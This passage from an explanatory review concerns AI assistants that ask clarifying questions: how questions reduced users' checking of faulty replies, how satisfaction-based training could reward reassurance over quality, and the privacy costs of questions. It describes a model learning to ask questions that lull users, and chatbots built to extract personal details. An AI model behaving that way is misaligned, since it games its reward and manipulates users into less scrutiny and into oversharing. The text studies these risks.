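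One explanation is that people who have discussed the installation with the assistant regard it as settled and don't check the date. Another is that people accepted more because the replies suited them better, since the assistant had fitted those paragraphs to their own choices. It followed a randomly picked preference in the remaining part, and throughout the replies to people who answered no questions. Requests for a change based on personal preference did fall, from 19% of replies to 11%. Zheng and colleagues say their study can't separate these explanations and think both probably contributed.

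An experiment could separate the two explanations by asking every participant the questions but tailoring the replies to the answers for only half of them. If people check less because they were asked, even a needless question could make them careless. If they check less because the replies fit better, an assistant that remembers their preferences could have the same effect without asking anything.

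People in the study were also making decisions for invented situations and didn't have to live with the results, so they may have checked less carefully than they would have for themselves. The main experiment tested only one kind of fault, broken requirements. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out. People may miss most factual errors whether or not the assistant asks them anything.

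### Satisfaction as a reward

In this experiment, questions raised satisfaction even though both groups saw the same number of planted faults. Some of the increase was deserved, because the replies matched people's preferences better. But training a model on satisfaction ratings would reward it for the whole increase and would not penalize it for the faults that people no longer noticed. The model could learn to ask questions partly because they reassure people.

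Counting corrections instead of asking for ratings wouldn't solve the problem. A developer who treated every unchanged reply as a success would have counted 39% of the faulty replies as successes when the assistant asked no questions, and 52% when it did. Fewer corrections after a question can mean that the answer was better or that the user checked it less.

This also complicates judging a question only after the user has seen the answer it leads to, because real people who have just answered a question might be too easily pleased with the result. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their double-turn method by comparing each final answer with the one the simulated user expected.

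One remedy is to have someone who took no part in the conversation judge the final answer against a list of what the user needed. Automatic tests can do this for tasks such as coding, as they do in CollabLLM's reward, though the people in CollabLLM's user study rated their own documents. Zheng and colleagues suggest running extra checks on the parts of a reply that the assistant asked about, since users are likely to look less closely there.

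### Questions about personal details

Answering a question can also mean giving up some privacy, and none of the rewards described so far includes a penalty for that. Sayres and colleagues' assistant asked one person about recent infections, surgeries or injuries. The answer may have helped explain a test result, but it could also reveal something the person had not planned to share. A company may keep such answers long after the user gives them.

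People tell chatbots a lot about themselves even without much prompting. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal information in 18% to 20% of turns when people used ChatGPT as an adviser or assistant, and in more than 35% when they used it as a companion. In *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users* (2024), people gave more information to a chatbot than in a questionnaire, and only 24% said they did anything to protect their privacy when talking to chatbots.

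Direct questions can get many more people to disclose personal details than a voluntary form does. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 502 people, some of whom talked to chatbots set up to seek personal details. More than 90% of the people who talked to these chatbots disclosed some, compared with 24% of people who saw a voluntary form offering a more personalised chat in return. People saw less risk in the questions when the chatbot was sympathetic and supportive than when it asked bluntly, and they trusted the sympathetic version about as much as an ordinary chatbot.

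An ordinary clarifying question has a different purpose, but users can't always tell why an assistant is asking. A model trained to seem engaged, or to learn as much as possible about the user, might ask for personal details it doesn't need, such as the hobbies of the job-seeking astrophysicist in STaR-GATE.

European Union data protection law includes the principle of data minimisation, which *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) describes as collecting only the personal information that a stated purpose requires. This is close to the earlier test for whether a missing detail matters. If the best answer is the same whatever the user's age, an assistant shouldn't ask their age. If age does matter, the loss of privacy still belongs in c, so the answer has to improve by more than it would for a question about gallons.

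The wording of a question can reduce that burden. In interviews for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), no participant wanted an assistant to ask a profiling question about disability. The researchers recommend that assistants work with a person's needs instead of a diagnosis. For example, an assistant planning a walk could ask whether the route should avoid stairs, and the user wouldn't have to explain why.

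Guessing doesn't always protect privacy either, because assistants can infer a disability from what people write and how they behave. The user may then never learn what the assistant has assumed, whereas a question about stairs at least lets them correct the assumption or decline to answer. Inferences about what people want can also be systematically biased. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that asking can reduce this bias, though it takes the user some effort.
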